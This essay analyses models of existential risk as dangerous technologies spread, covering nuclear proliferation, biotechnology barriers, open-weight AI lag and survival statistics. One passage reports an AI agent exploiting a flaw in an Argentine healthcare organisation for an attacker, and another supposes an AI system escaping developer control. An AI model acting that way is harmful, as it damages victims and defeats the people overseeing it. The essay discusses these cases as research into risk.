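The formula for a constant number of actors can't be used when the number is growing, because it would multiply the final number by the whole elapsed time, as if everyone who has access at the end had had it from the beginning. This would be like estimating a company's total wage bill since its founding by multiplying this year's wages by the company's age.

If the number of actors doubles every two years, it reaches about 23,000 after 29 years, and most of them gained access recently. Together they have had access for about 67,000 actor-years, which makes the cumulative chance of a catastrophe about 49%. The draft's method would give 672,000 actor-years and a 99.9% chance, because it wrongly treats every actor as having had access for all 29 years.

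The graph also uses a growth rate that doubles the number of actors every 1.4 years instead of every two. The table shows how each mistake changes the median time to catastrophe.

| Number of actors doubles every | Final number times elapsed years | Exposure added up year by year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 years (the draft's graph) | 17 years | 21 years |
| 2 years (the draft's stated assumption) | 23 years | 29 years |

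Correcting both moves the median from about 17 years to about 29. The cumulative chance of catastrophe also rises more slowly, taking almost eighteen years to go from 1% to 99%, compared with less than eleven in the draft.

Part of the conclusion holds even if Sotos's *P* is badly wrong. While the number of actors grows exponentially, the probability of catastrophe rises from 1% to 99% in about nine doublings, almost regardless of how dangerous each actor is. If the number doubles every two years, making every actor ten times safer would delay the median date of catastrophe by less than seven years. Several decades of such growth would therefore probably bring catastrophe.

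The model cannot determine when the dangerous period begins. The draft's dates, which it describes as illustrative, come from treating 2020 as the tenth year of the calculation. On that schedule, the chance of catastrophe is 37% by 2026 and 98.7% by 2030. Reaching the end of 2026 safely is therefore only mild evidence against the schedule, but reaching the end of 2030 safely would be much stronger evidence.

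Shovelain and Turchin also model a case in which each actor becomes more dangerous as technology improves. The risk then rises from almost zero to certainty in about one doubling. This jump comes directly from the assumption. In their example, each actor's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe passes 100% in just under three years, which is impossible for a probability. The draft contains a note acknowledging the problem, but the problem isn't fixed.

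Exponential growth in access must also stop eventually. If the number of actors started at one and doubled every two years, it would exceed eight billion, roughly the whole human population, after 66 years. In the corrected example, the median time to catastrophe would be about 86 years if growth stopped at 1,000 actors and about 700 years if it stopped at 100. The number of actors who eventually have access can therefore matter more than how fast access first spreads.

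A smaller disaster might stop it by frightening governments into restricting the technology or by destroying the industries that make it. The draft cites an estimate that catastrophes short of extinction are two or three times as likely as extinction. If so, a smaller one would come first about 67% to 75% of the time. Shovelain and Turchin think this protection could fail if access spread so fast that many attacks happened at once. When posting the draft online, one of them wrote that work on it had stopped in 2018 but that the idea of ever-faster growth in accumulated risk "still holds". Whether it does depends on how access to real technologies has spread.

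### Nuclear weapons have spread slowly

In March 1963, when four states had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy said he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975, unless efforts to stop the spread of these weapons succeeded. In 1975 there were six, or seven if one counts India, which had tested a device but had not yet built an arsenal. There are now nine. The latest, North Korea, first tested a weapon in 2006.

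The number of nuclear-armed states grew from four to nine in 63 years, or about 1.3% a year, which gives a doubling time of more than fifty years. This is close to the rate in Sotos's example and much slower than a doubling every two years. Access has sometimes shrunk. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory. Several other states, including Sweden, South Korea and Taiwan, worked towards a bomb and stopped.

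The basic physics of nuclear weapons has been public for decades, but lasting knowledge (premise 2) is not enough to spread access. Many states have been held back by the need for enriched uranium or plutonium. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 committed most states to doing without nuclear weapons, and American protection gave allies less reason to build them. Kennedy's forecast may have been reasonable for a world without these efforts. If so, the record shows that determined governments can hold back a technology with a physical bottleneck. It is much weaker evidence about software, which doesn't depend on a scarce material like plutonium.

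Sotos's model also fits nuclear weapons badly, because states do not usually start nuclear wars independently of one another. The danger comes from pairs of hostile states. Four states can form 6 pairs and nine can form 36, but most pairs, such as Britain and France, pose almost no danger, and a few pose nearly all of it. A new nuclear state therefore adds far more risk if it has a nuclear-armed enemy next door, but the model would count every new state equally.

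### Biology has become cheaper faster than it has become easy

Sequencing a human genome cost roughly $95 million in 2001 and about $500 in 2022. Shovelain and Turchin treat such falling prices as a sign that the power to make pathogens is spreading at least as fast as computing power. But sequencing only reads DNA, and an attacker would also have to write it, turn it into a working virus, grow the virus and spread it. The price of making DNA has fallen much less than the price of reading it, and money may not be the main obstacle for most people.

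Clancy cites a 2014 book by the weapons-programme researcher Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, which concludes that the main obstacle to biological weapons has been the difficulty of the research. The main obstacle to nuclear terrorism has been getting the materials. People learn much of the necessary skill by practising beside someone who already has it, and written instructions leave a lot out. For example, when members of Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax from a Tokyo rooftop in 1993, they used a strain made for animal vaccines.

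An older analysis from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point concludes the opposite, that low skill does not prevent someone from using a weapon of mass destruction. It cites a Texas actress who pleaded guilty in 2013 to sending letters poisoned with ricin, which comes from castor beans and does not spread from person to person. For premise 3, ricin belongs with chemical weapons because it harms only the people exposed to it. The case shows that an amateur can make a biological poison, but it is weak evidence that an amateur could make a contagious virus.

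Clancy expects AI to lower some of the skill barriers substantially, but doubts how far a model trained on text can teach skills that nobody has written down. The 2025 laboratory trial, in which few novices completed the core tasks with or without AI, supports that doubt for the models of the time. Better written answers would not solve this problem, but a tool that controlled laboratory robots, or watched a beginner through a camera and corrected mistakes, could get around it. So could commercial laboratories that run experiments to order, because their customers would not need the skills themselves.

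Forecasters in the 2022 tournament did not expect steady exponential growth in the danger. Clancy reports their median estimates of the chance that an engineered pathogen will have killed more than 1% of humanity by each of three dates. The differences between these estimates imply the following yearly risks.

| Period | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| To the end of 2030 | 0.03% | 0.15% |
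| 2031 to 2050 | 0.06% | 0.36% |
| 2051 to 2100 | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Both groups expected the risk to more than double after 2030. After 2050, the superforecasters' figure barely changes, while the experts' falls by six-sevenths. That fall may be so large partly because of careless long-range answers, since few people check that their forecasts for 2050 and 2100 imply sensible rates in between. Neither group's forecasts fit a risk that doubles every few years. The forecasters presumably expected access to level off, defences to catch up, or both.

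### AI capabilities spread within months

A company can withdraw an AI model only if it has kept the weights private. The time between the best private models and equally capable open-weight ones therefore roughly measures how long a new ability stays under its maker's control.

Open-weight models are only months behind the most capable AI models. Epoch AI, a research organisation, puts the average lag in general capability since January 2026 at four months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found on 3 December that the best open-weight model was 93 days behind. The gap in cyberattack skills is somewhat wider, at six to seven months according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. A British government institute estimated four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds*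 (2026).

These lags make access look wider than it is. The largest open models need equipment that few people own. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes an analysis by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, in which the recommended setup for one leading model uses at least 64 specialised chips. On a widely used index of ability, the best open model that runs on a single chip scored 23 points below the leader. A well-funded group could rent the machines. A lone attacker would have to use a weaker model or pay a company to run a stronger one, which would give that company a chance to notice the misuse.

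The lag also depends on policy. By November 2026, Chinese companies, which build most of the best open models, were finding it harder to keep up because of tighter American controls on chips and new defences against copying one model's abilities into another. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reports an estimate that the gap could grow to nine months. Even nine months is a short time to prepare for an ability that will then be available indefinitely. The Soviet Union tested its first nuclear bomb four years after the United States did, even with spies inside the American project.

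Computer crime shows what can happen after capable tools spread. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. The attackers combine cheap open models, or illegally resold access to private ones, with software that security professionals wrote to test their clients' defences. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina. The attacker chose the target and asked an AI agent for a way in, without explaining how to look for one. The agent found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes.

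According to the NCSC, none of the weaknesses were new, and good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency as finding that the tools gave a typical attacker "no new capability". The tools worked faster, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run. They were also noisy, which makes them easier to detect, although the agency warned that later tools might be stealthier. A week later, the agency published a post with a more urgent title, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

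In 2025 the NCSC forecast that by 2027 AI tools would almost certainly help attackers exploit known flaws and increase the volume of attacks on systems whose owners had not fixed them. This happened earlier than forecast. It is good evidence that access to AI capabilities spreads quickly and that defenders can fall behind even when they know what to do. This is relevant to premise 4 as well as premise 3.

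The number of new attackers is harder to estimate. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*, a security firm found 8,105 machines running this kind of software, but some belong to legitimate testers, and one criminal may run dozens. Much of the increase could come from existing criminals who now attack more targets. In Sotos's terms, each actor would then be able to do more, but *E* would change little.

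None of these attacks came close to ending civilization. Victims of computer crime are also unusually able to recover, which would be impossible after an existential catastrophe. A hospital that recovers from one attack can strengthen its systems before the next. Johnson reports that Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director at the US National Security Agency, likens the coming years to a forest fire that does widespread damage but clears the brush.

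### Whether newcomers are more or less dangerous

Sotos's model gives every actor the same *P*, but the people who gain access later may differ from those who had it first. *P* combines the chance that an actor tries to cause a catastrophe in a given year with the chance that an attempt succeeds, and cheaper and easier tools affect both.

The early users of a dangerous technology are usually states or trained professionals. The professionals have years of education, colleagues who would notice odd behaviour, and careers to lose. Wider access brings in people without those ties, who may be more likely to attempt misuse. But their attempts are less likely to work, at least until the tools make up for their lack of skill.

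Suppose 1,000 experts each have a one-in-a-million chance per year of making an attempt, and one attempt in ten would succeed. Their combined risk is 0.01% a year. Then 100,000 less skilled people gain access. Each is ten times as likely as an expert to try, but only one attempt in a thousand would succeed. The newcomers add 0.1% a year, making the total risk eleven times what it was, even though the average risk per person, *P*, has fallen by about nine-tenths. A falling average is therefore not reassuring by itself. If the number of actors doubles, the average has to halve for the total risk to stay level. If the newcomers add any risk, this also requires the original actors to become less dangerous.

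Better defences could make everyone's attempts less likely to succeed, and more skilled people can help build them. The spread of biological skills that might produce another attacker also produces vaccine researchers and people who would recognise an unusual outbreak. Licensing and screening would instead limit the number of actors or catch them early. Nobody knows *P* for any of these groups, and an error common to all the estimates would not average out as the number of actors grew.

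The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judges that AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want but highly likely to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of their work. If this applies beyond computer crime, AI mostly raises the chance that an attempt succeeds. This increase matters most for people who already want to do enormous harm but have lacked the competence.

The danger would grow further if AI let would-be attackers work alone. A plot that needs ten specialists can fail because one of them refuses, talks or goes to the police. In 1972, two college students in Chicago planned to kill most of humanity with bacteria and repopulate the world with a small group they had chosen. Recruits informed on them before they could release anything. An AI system that supplied the expertise an attacker lacked would remove that protection, unless its developer had trained it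 to refuse or arranged for someone to review suspicious requests.

### How many people want to end the world

If only a few people would ever deliberately use a world-ending technology, their number limits the risk of deliberate use, however widely access spreads. Suppose 80 people in the world, about one in 100 million, would use it if they could. If 10,000 people chosen at random gained access, there would be about a 1 in 10,000 chance that the group included one of the 80, whereas universal access would reach them all. But people who want a weapon look for one, so they are likely to be among the first to take advantage of wider access, and an estimate based on random selection understates the early risk.

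Few groups are known to have planned killing on a vast scale and taken practical steps towards it. Aum Shinrikyo and the Chicago students are the clearest examples. One of the two teenagers who attacked Columbine High School in 1999 had written that he wanted to kill all of humanity, and other mass murderers have expressed similar wishes. Most terrorists have narrower aims, such as territory, revenge or political change, and usually belong to a community that a contagious disease would also kill. States have had biological weapons programmes, but none has used such weapons on a large scale since Japan did so in China during the Second World War.

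The number of people who have tried to end the world may greatly understate the number who would try if they had the means, because people rarely attempt what they believe to be impossible. On the other hand, people who say they hate humanity may never try to destroy it, because such a long and dangerous project requires patience and self-control that violent, despairing people often lack. *The Bioethicist Who Cried “Synthetic Biology”* (2017) examines why bioethicists, almost since their field began, have predicted catastrophic bioterrorism whenever a new biotechnology appeared. The failure of those predictions so far is some evidence that few people have the motive, but we would expect the same result if plenty of people had the motive and none had the skill.

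Trained scientists can be dangerous too. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a researcher at an army laboratory that worked on defences against biological weapons, though he died before any trial. If about 10,000 people had comparable access to dangerous pathogens over fifty years, one such attack would imply a rate of 1 in 500,000 per person per year. For *P* to be as high as 1 in 10 million in this group, one attack in twenty would have to end civilization. That looks much too high for attackers like Ivins, whose letters could not have started an epidemic and who, in the FBI's view, probably wanted to revive support for an anthrax vaccine. A rate based on one event and a guessed number of people is weak evidence, but it suggests that Sotos's example is pessimistic for vetted professionals, though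 it is little guide to the risk from everyone else.

People could cause a catastrophe without intending to. Shovelain and Turchin think the most dangerous actors may be those who take a risk for ordinary reasons, such as profit or an advantage over rivals, and underestimate the harm to others. A laboratory studying how a virus might become more contagious could release it by accident, and each additional laboratory doing such work would add to the chance of a release, even if it were careful and well-meaning.

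For AI, accidents of this kind are the main existential worry. The relevant actors are therefore the developers able to build a system that people could not control, and at the frontier these are still a handful of companies. Open-weight models let many more people modify and run systems that were recently the best in the world. If one of those systems escaped control, defenders would have models several months more advanced, provided those models were still under control.

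## What survival since 1945 does and does not show

Little is known about how dangerous each actor is, so it is natural to look at the historical record instead. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, and no technology has ended civilization. How reassuring that record is depends on how likely it would have been if the danger were high.

### What a clean record rules out

Suppose an event has the same chance *p* of happening each year, and the years are independent. The chance of *n* years without it is (1 − *p*) to the power *n*. To find the highest rate that fits a clean record reasonably well, set this chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

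$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, and in the 77 years since then neither it nor its successor, Russia, has fought a nuclear war with the United States. Statisticians use the rule of three to put an upper limit on the yearly risk of an event that hasn't happened yet. They divide three by the number of years, which here gives about 4% a year. If the yearly risk had been higher than that, the chance of going 77 years without such a war would have been less than 5%.

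The table shows how well the record fits various rates. That fit alone cannot establish that the true rate is 95% likely to be below 4%, because that probability also depends on what one believed before looking at the record.

| Yearly chance of war | Chance of 77 years without one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.03% |
| 4% | 4% |
| 1% | 46% |
| 0.1% | 93% |
| 0.01% | 99% |

The record is strong evidence against an annual rate of 10%, but it does little to distinguish between lower rates. It is about twice as likely at 0.1% as at 1%, so someone who thought those two rates equally plausible should now favour the lower one by two to one. Yet the chance of war over the next century is 63% at the higher of these rates and 10% at the lower.

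Lowering the limit to 0.1% a year would take about 3,000 years of peace. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues could set a tight limit on the rate of natural extinction because they had up to two million years of survival data. Ten years without a catastrophe from a new technology rules out only rates above about 26% a year.

The calculation also treats all years alike, although the danger has varied greatly. The Stanford engineer Martin Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, thinks the worst month of the Cuban missile crisis probably accounted for more than a tenth of all the risk in 66 years of nuclear deterrence. If most of the risk comes from such crises, the relevant evidence is roughly one crisis that the world survived. By the same 5% standard, surviving one crisis rules out only a chance of war above 95%. The 4% limit still applies to the long-run average if crises arise at a steady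 rate, but it is almost no help in predicting how the next crisis would end.

### Learning from near misses

Engineers have the same problem with machines that have not yet failed. Hellman's example is Concorde, the supersonic airliner, which had no fatal crash until July 2000, when a tyre burst and ruptured a fuel tank, and the leaking fuel caught fire. Concorde's tyres had been failing ten to a hundred times as often as those of slower airliners, and more than a tenth of the failures had punctured a tank. Engineers could have seen the danger before the crash by estimating the chance of each step and multiplying those chances together.

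Hellman applied this method, called probabilistic risk assessment, to nuclear deterrence in 2008, looking only at wars that might begin with a crisis over Cuba. *Chance of nuclear war is greater than you think* (2009) gives his main inputs. Three events that could have set off such a crisis happened in fifty years, a rate of 6% a year. A third of such events would lead to a major crisis, and 10% to 50% of major crises would lead to the use of a nuclear weapon. Multiplied together, these figures imply a 0.2% to 1% chance of nuclear use each year.

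Hellman compared the resulting risk of full-scale war to living among 200 to 5,000 nuclear power plants. At the failure rate he used for a plant, that is about 0.02% to 0.5% a year. He considered this a lower bound because it left out every route to war except Cuba. But the estimate rests on only three initiating events, one of which became a major crisis, and on his own judgments about the chances of nuclear use and escalation.

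He later switched to a simpler argument. In *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA* (2020), he rejects a 10% annual risk of nuclear war because it would have given the world less than a 1 in 500 chance of avoiding one for sixty years. He rejects 0.1% because it would mean that current policies could continue for about a thousand years before a war. At one major crisis every 66 years, that period would contain fifteen crises, and he thinks at least one would probably end in nuclear war. This leaves an estimate of about 1% a year, with a range from 0.3% to 3%.

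The case against 0.1% a year is weak. That rate gives a 63% chance of war within a thousand years, so expecting a war in that time is no reason to reject it. Hellman's *CMC at 60* (2022) puts the chance that a crisis like the one in 1962 becomes a full-scale war at more than 10%. One such crisis every 66 years, each with a 10% chance of war, gives only 0.15% a year. To reach 1% a year from these crises alone, two out of three would have to end in war. Lesser crises and accidents could make up the difference, but Hellman does not estimate how much they add.

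Even the participants disagreed about how dangerous the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 was. Kennedy put the risk at between one in three and even, which would imply a yearly rate of 0.5% to 0.8%, assuming one such crisis every 66 years. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put it at one in 100, which would imply 0.015%. Neither man knew at the time that Soviet submarines near Cuba carried nuclear torpedoes, or that Soviet forces on the island had battlefield nuclear weapons to use against an invasion.

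Later evidence has not settled how close one submarine came to firing a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, the captain ordered his crew to ready the torpedo, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, stopped him. By others, Arkhipov helped calm the captain, but the submarine never came close to firing. Hellman thinks a 25% chance of use is a reasonable estimate if the more alarming account is right.

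*A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) lists 60 incidents that might have led to nuclear war. It does not rate how close each one came, because experts disagree too much. Some think many incidents came quite close, while others think none has since the Second World War. The political scientist Andrew Bennett says any such list is incomplete and biased, because governments keep many of the records secret.

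A longer list of incidents would not settle the question by itself. Between 1977 and 1983, operators of the American warning system held 999 conferences to check signs of a possible missile attack, and all were false alarms. By the rule of three, the chance that one such alarm leads to war is below about 0.3%. At about 143 alarms a year, that puts the limit on the yearly risk at 43%, the same limit the rule gives for seven years without a war. Harmless incidents narrow the estimate only if someone can judge how many more things would have had to go wrong to start a war.

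### Published estimates of nuclear war risk

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) models one route to nuclear war, in which the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm for an attack and launches its missiles in response. It uses a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that would lead to a launch. First, operators must check a warning sign and fail to rule it out. In each year with published data, either zero or two alarms passed these checks and reached a higher-level conference. Officers must then decide to consult the country's leader, who must decide to launch before learning that the alarm is false.

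Barrett and colleagues had to estimate the chance of failures that have never happened. They began by treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then adjusted for the cases that ended safely. After *n* safe cases, this gives an average failure probability of

$$\frac{1}{n+2}$$

A single safe case therefore gives an average of one in three. The researchers knew of only one false alarm that had led a leader to consider immediate nuclear retaliation, when Russian radar detected a Norwegian scientific rocket in 1995. With so little evidence, the starting assumption strongly affects the answer, and they acknowledge that the method is better at giving a range than a best estimate. They had to assume that alarm rates from 1977 to 1983 still applied, because the US military had stopped publishing them.

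Their median estimate is 0.9% a year and their mean is 2%, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 7%. If leaders never believe an alarm outside a crisis, the median falls to 0.3% and the mean to 1%. So about half of the mean risk comes from calm periods, which lists of famous crises leave out.

Surveys give mostly lower figures. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters to estimate the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least ten million people before 2045. The median estimate was 5% among the experts and 1% among the superforecasters. The researchers also calculated yearly rates from earlier surveys, including a 1997 survey of 11 nuclear experts and Senator Richard Lugar's 2005 survey of 79 security specialists.

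| Estimate | Event | Yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| Hellman, 2008 | Full-scale war through a crisis over Cuba | 0.02% to 0.5% |
| Hellman, later | Full-scale war by any route | 0.3% to 3% |
| Barrett and colleagues | US or Russian launch after a false alarm | 0.9% (median), 2% (mean) |
| 1997 survey | Any use of nuclear weapons in combat | 0.68% |
| Lugar survey, 2005 | Any nuclear attack, including by terrorists | 2.2% |
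| 2022 tournament | A tenth of humanity killed | 0.11% (experts), 0.05% (superforecasters) |
| Williams and colleagues | At least ten million people killed | 0.25% (experts), 0.05% (superforecasters) |

The estimates vary partly because they cover different events, and a single bomb used in combat is much more likely than a war that kills a tenth of humanity. The record since 1945 can resolve little of the remaining disagreement. The chance of 77 years of peace would be 96% at a yearly risk of 0.05% and 21% at 2%. Peace for that long is therefore less than five times as likely at the lower rate, although the rates differ by a factor of forty. The forecasters also knew about the long peace when they made their estimates, so lowering those estimates because of it would count the same evidence twice.

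The experts in the 2024 survey spread the risk fairly evenly over five rivalries, but the 4% limit covers only the one between Washington and Moscow. India and Pakistan have both openly had nuclear weapons since 1998, and 28 years without a nuclear war between them rules out only annual rates above about 10%.

None of the figures in the table is an estimate of existential risk, which is much more uncertain. In a database compiled by Aird (2020), the lowest estimate for nuclear war is a 0.005% chance of extinction or unrecoverable collapse within a century. Another calculation combines Barrett and colleagues' rate with a survey of seven researchers, one of whom had designed it. The resulting expected loss is 0.29% of humanity's future potential each year, or about 25% over a century, roughly 5,000 times the lowest estimate. Aird warns that many of the estimators had probably seen one another's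 figures, so even close agreement would have been weak evidence.

### No one records an extinction

Anyone able to check for past extinctions will find none, however high the risk was, because an extinction would leave nobody to record it. This problem is called observer selection. If 1,000 planets like the earth had each faced a 1% yearly risk of extinction since 1949, about 461 would still have people on them after 77 years. If the risk had been 4% a year, only about 43 would. In both cases, the people still alive would find no extinction in their past. A war that killed ten million people, by contrast, would leave billions of people who could record it.

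Some people conclude that humanity's survival is no evidence about the risk of extinction. Others reply that our existence is evidence of a low risk, because many more planets would have people on them if the risk were low. They disagree about how to reason from the fact that one exists, and more data cannot resolve that.

Selection matters much less for disasters with many survivors. Suppose a war that would kill half of humanity had an even chance of happening. On average, two-thirds of the people alive afterwards would live in a world where it had not happened, compared with half if the war killed nobody. The long nuclear peace is therefore fair evidence about the rate of nuclear war, though weak for the reasons above.

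Near misses also help with the selection problem. If extinction usually follows a crisis that people could also survive, survivors on a dangerous planet will tend to have a history of narrow escapes. A catastrophe without warning, such as the release of an unusually deadly pathogen, might leave no such history on the planets that avoided it.

### The universal doomsday argument

Observer selection can also lead to a more pessimistic conclusion. *Universal Doomsday*, by Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin, starts with the earlier estimate that a civilization has a 2⁻ᴺ chance of surviving all *N* independent threats it faces, then lowers that chance because we live early in our civilization's possible history.

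In the original doomsday argument, humanity might either die out soon or spread to other planets and eventually include *R* times as many people, where *R* could easily be a billion. A randomly chosen person would be certain to live as early as we do if humanity died out soon, but would have only a 1 in *R* chance of doing so if it spread. Someone who began by thinking the two futures equally likely should therefore come to think early extinction *R* times as likely as the long future.

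The existence of many civilizations weakens this argument. What matters then is the fraction *f* of civilizations that live long. Write *D* for the observation that we live early. Its probability is

$$P(D\mid f)=\frac{1}{1+f(R-1)}$$

If *f* is large, most individuals belong to huge, long-lived civilizations and very few live early, so our early position is evidence that *f* is small. To find our own chance of surviving, average *f* over its possible values, giving more weight to those that make *D* likely:

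$$P(\text{survive}\mid D)=\frac{\int_0^1 f\,P(f)\,P(D\mid f)\,df}{\int_0^1 P(f)\,P(D\mid f)\,df}$$

Here *P*(*f*) is the prior, meaning how plausible each value seemed before taking our early position into account. With *N* independent threats and a uniform prior for the fraction of civilizations that survive each one, the result is approximately

$$\frac{N!}{(\ln R)^N}$$

as long as ln *R* is much larger than *N*. The table gives exact results for an *R* of one billion.

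| Number of threats | Prior chance of survival | Chance after the update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 4.8% |
| 2 | 25% | 0.46% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 0.07% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 0.003% |

With one threat, 4.8% is far better than the original argument's one in a billion. But the update lowers the chance of survival more with each extra threat, and the result depends heavily on the prior. Suppose half of all civilizations survive each threat, and we expect to face about three threats but are unsure of the number. The prior chance of survival is roughly 40% whether the probability of facing many threats falls off like a bell curve or somewhat more slowly, like an exponential. After the update, it is about 2% with the bell curve and about 1 in 250,000 with the exponential, and nobody has evidence that could settle which curve is right.

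The update also rests on the disputed assumption that each of us is a random choice from the individuals who actually exist. Under the rival self-indication assumption, each of us is a random choice from everyone who might have existed, which favours theories with more observers. A universe full of long-lived civilizations has far more observers, and favouring it for that reason exactly cancels the update, leaving the survival chance at 2 to the power −*N*. Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin disagree among themselves about the self-indication assumption and reject it only to explore the consequences.

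Accepting the self-indication assumption does not necessarily restore optimism. *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations* (Olson and Ord, 2021) considers civilizations that spread across many galaxies if they survive. Their expansion leaves less empty space where new civilizations like ours can arise. The assumption favours universes with many civilizations in our position, which are those where few expand. If *q* is the chance that a civilization at our stage goes on to expand, this divides the prior weight of each value of *q* by *q*. Someone who thought *q* was equally likely to be 10% or 90% would end up 90% confident in the lower figure, and their average estimate would fall from 50% to 18%.

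Olson and Ord show that the adjustment applies separately to each independent obstacle that all civilizations face, so it applies to extinction even though a civilization might instead choose not to expand. The same reasoning predicts that fast intergalactic travel is impractical, so evidence that such travel is practical would count against the argument. Neither this argument nor the universal doomsday argument uses information about particular weapons, so neither can show which technology is dangerous or whether its risk is rising.

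### Why an uncertain rate matters

At a known risk of 1% a year, the chance of surviving 1,000 years is about 0.005%. But the evidence above leaves the rate very uncertain, and averaging the survival chances at each possible rate gives a higher figure than calculating the survival chance from the average rate.

Suppose the yearly rate *r* is constant but unknown, with an average of *m*. A simple way to describe the uncertainty is an exponential distribution, one of the gamma family, in which low rates are the most plausible and high ones become steadily less so. Averaging the survival chance over all possible rates gives

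$$\int_0^\infty \frac{1}{m}e^{-r/m}\,e^{-rt}\,dr=\frac{1}{1+mt}$$

If the annual risk is uncertain but averages 1%, the chance of surviving 1,000 years is 1/11, or about 9%. That is roughly 2,000 times the chance of surviving if the risk is known to be 1% a year.

| Years | Rate known to be 1% | Rate uncertain, averaging 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 91% |
| 100 | 37% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 9% |
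| 10,000 | practically zero | 1% |

Uncertainty about the annual rate hardly changes the chance of surviving ten years, so it is no reason to worry less about the near future. Over a thousand years, nearly all the chance of survival comes from the possibility that the true rate is far below 1%, so the result depends on how plausible very low rates are. If a narrower gamma distribution put the rate at 1%, give or take about a third, the chance of surviving 1,000 years would be 0.1%.

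Barrett and colleagues' estimates show the same effect. If the risk of accidental nuclear war stayed at their mean of 2% a year, the chance of avoiding one for 1,000 years would be about two in a billion. But their range gives a 5% chance that the risk is 0.02% a year or less, and at 0.02% the chance of avoiding one for 1,000 years is 82%. That possibility alone raises the overall chance of avoiding one to at least 4%.

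Multiplying the same survival chance for each century assumes that surviving one century has no bearing on the chance of surviving the next. This is reasonable if the rate of risk is known, but if it is unknown, each century survived is evidence that the rate is low. In the example with an average of 1%, the chance of surviving the first century is 50%. Given survival up to that point, the chance is 67% for the second century and 91% for the tenth. These chances rise even if the underlying risk stays the same.

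The 16% chance of surviving ten centuries, given earlier, assumes that Ord's one in six is known to be the risk in every century. But one in six could instead be an average of different possible risks. Suppose there is an even chance that the risk is one in three per century and an even chance that it is practically zero. The chance of surviving ten centuries would then be 51%, and the chance of survival would never fall below 50%. A high average risk therefore makes eventual catastrophe nearly certain only if it is also nearly certain that the risk does not stay very low.

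### Differences between actors

People can also be uncertain about *P*, the yearly chance in Sotos's model that any one actor ends civilization. In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, Sotos writes that survival would be less likely if *P* varied around its mean instead of being the same for every actor, so his figures are a best case for any given mean. This is true if *P* differs between actors, but usually false if they all have the same, unknown *P*.

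If two actors each have a 1% chance of ending civilization this year, the chance of survival is 0.99 × 0.99, or 98.01%. If one has a 2% chance and the other none, it is 98%. As Sotos says, survival is slightly less likely in the second case, though the mean is the same. The difference almost disappears when there are many actors who each pose a tiny risk. For 10,000 actors with a mean *P* of 1 in 10 million, the chance of surviving 700 years is 49.66% if they all pose the same risk and 49.64% if one actor poses all of it.

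Sotos illustrates his remark with an actor who is certain to end civilization. Adding that actor to this group would reduce survival to zero, but it would also raise the mean *P* about a thousandfold, so the example does not show the effect of spread alone.

Now suppose that all 10,000 actors have the same *P*, which is equally likely to be zero or 2 in 10 million. The mean is still 1 in 10 million, but the chance of surviving 700 years rises to 62%. After 7,000 years it is still 50%, compared with 0.09% if *P* were known to equal the mean.

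## Whether the risk can fall fast enough for lasting survival

If the yearly risk stays at any fixed level above zero, catastrophe eventually becomes nearly certain. Lasting survival therefore depends on whether the yearly risk falls, and how fast.

### How fast the hazard has to fall

The chance of surviving to time *t* is *e* to the power of minus the cumulative risk up to that time. Over an unlimited future, this chance stays above zero only if the cumulative risk stays finite:

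$$\lim_{t\to\infty} S(t) > 0 \quad\text{if and only if}\quad \int_0^\infty h(s)\,ds < \infty$$

A hazard can fall towards zero but too slowly to pass this test. The table compares three hazards that all start at 0.1% a year. The first stays constant. The second falls roughly as 1/*t*. After *t* years it is 0.1% divided by (1 + *t*/1,000), so it takes 1,000 years to halve and another 2,000 to halve again. The third falls exponentially, losing about 63% of its value every 1,000 years.

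| Years | Constant | Falls as 1/*t* | Falls exponentially |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 91% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 50% | 53% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 9% | 37% |
| 1 million | practically zero | 0.1% | 37% |
| 1 billion | practically zero | 0.0001% | 37% |

For the first thousand years, the two falling hazards give nearly the same chance of survival, but after that the chances diverge. If the hazard falls as 1/*t*, the cumulative risk grows ever more slowly but without limit, so catastrophe is eventually certain. If it falls exponentially, the cumulative risk never exceeds 1, so the chance of survival never drops below 37%.

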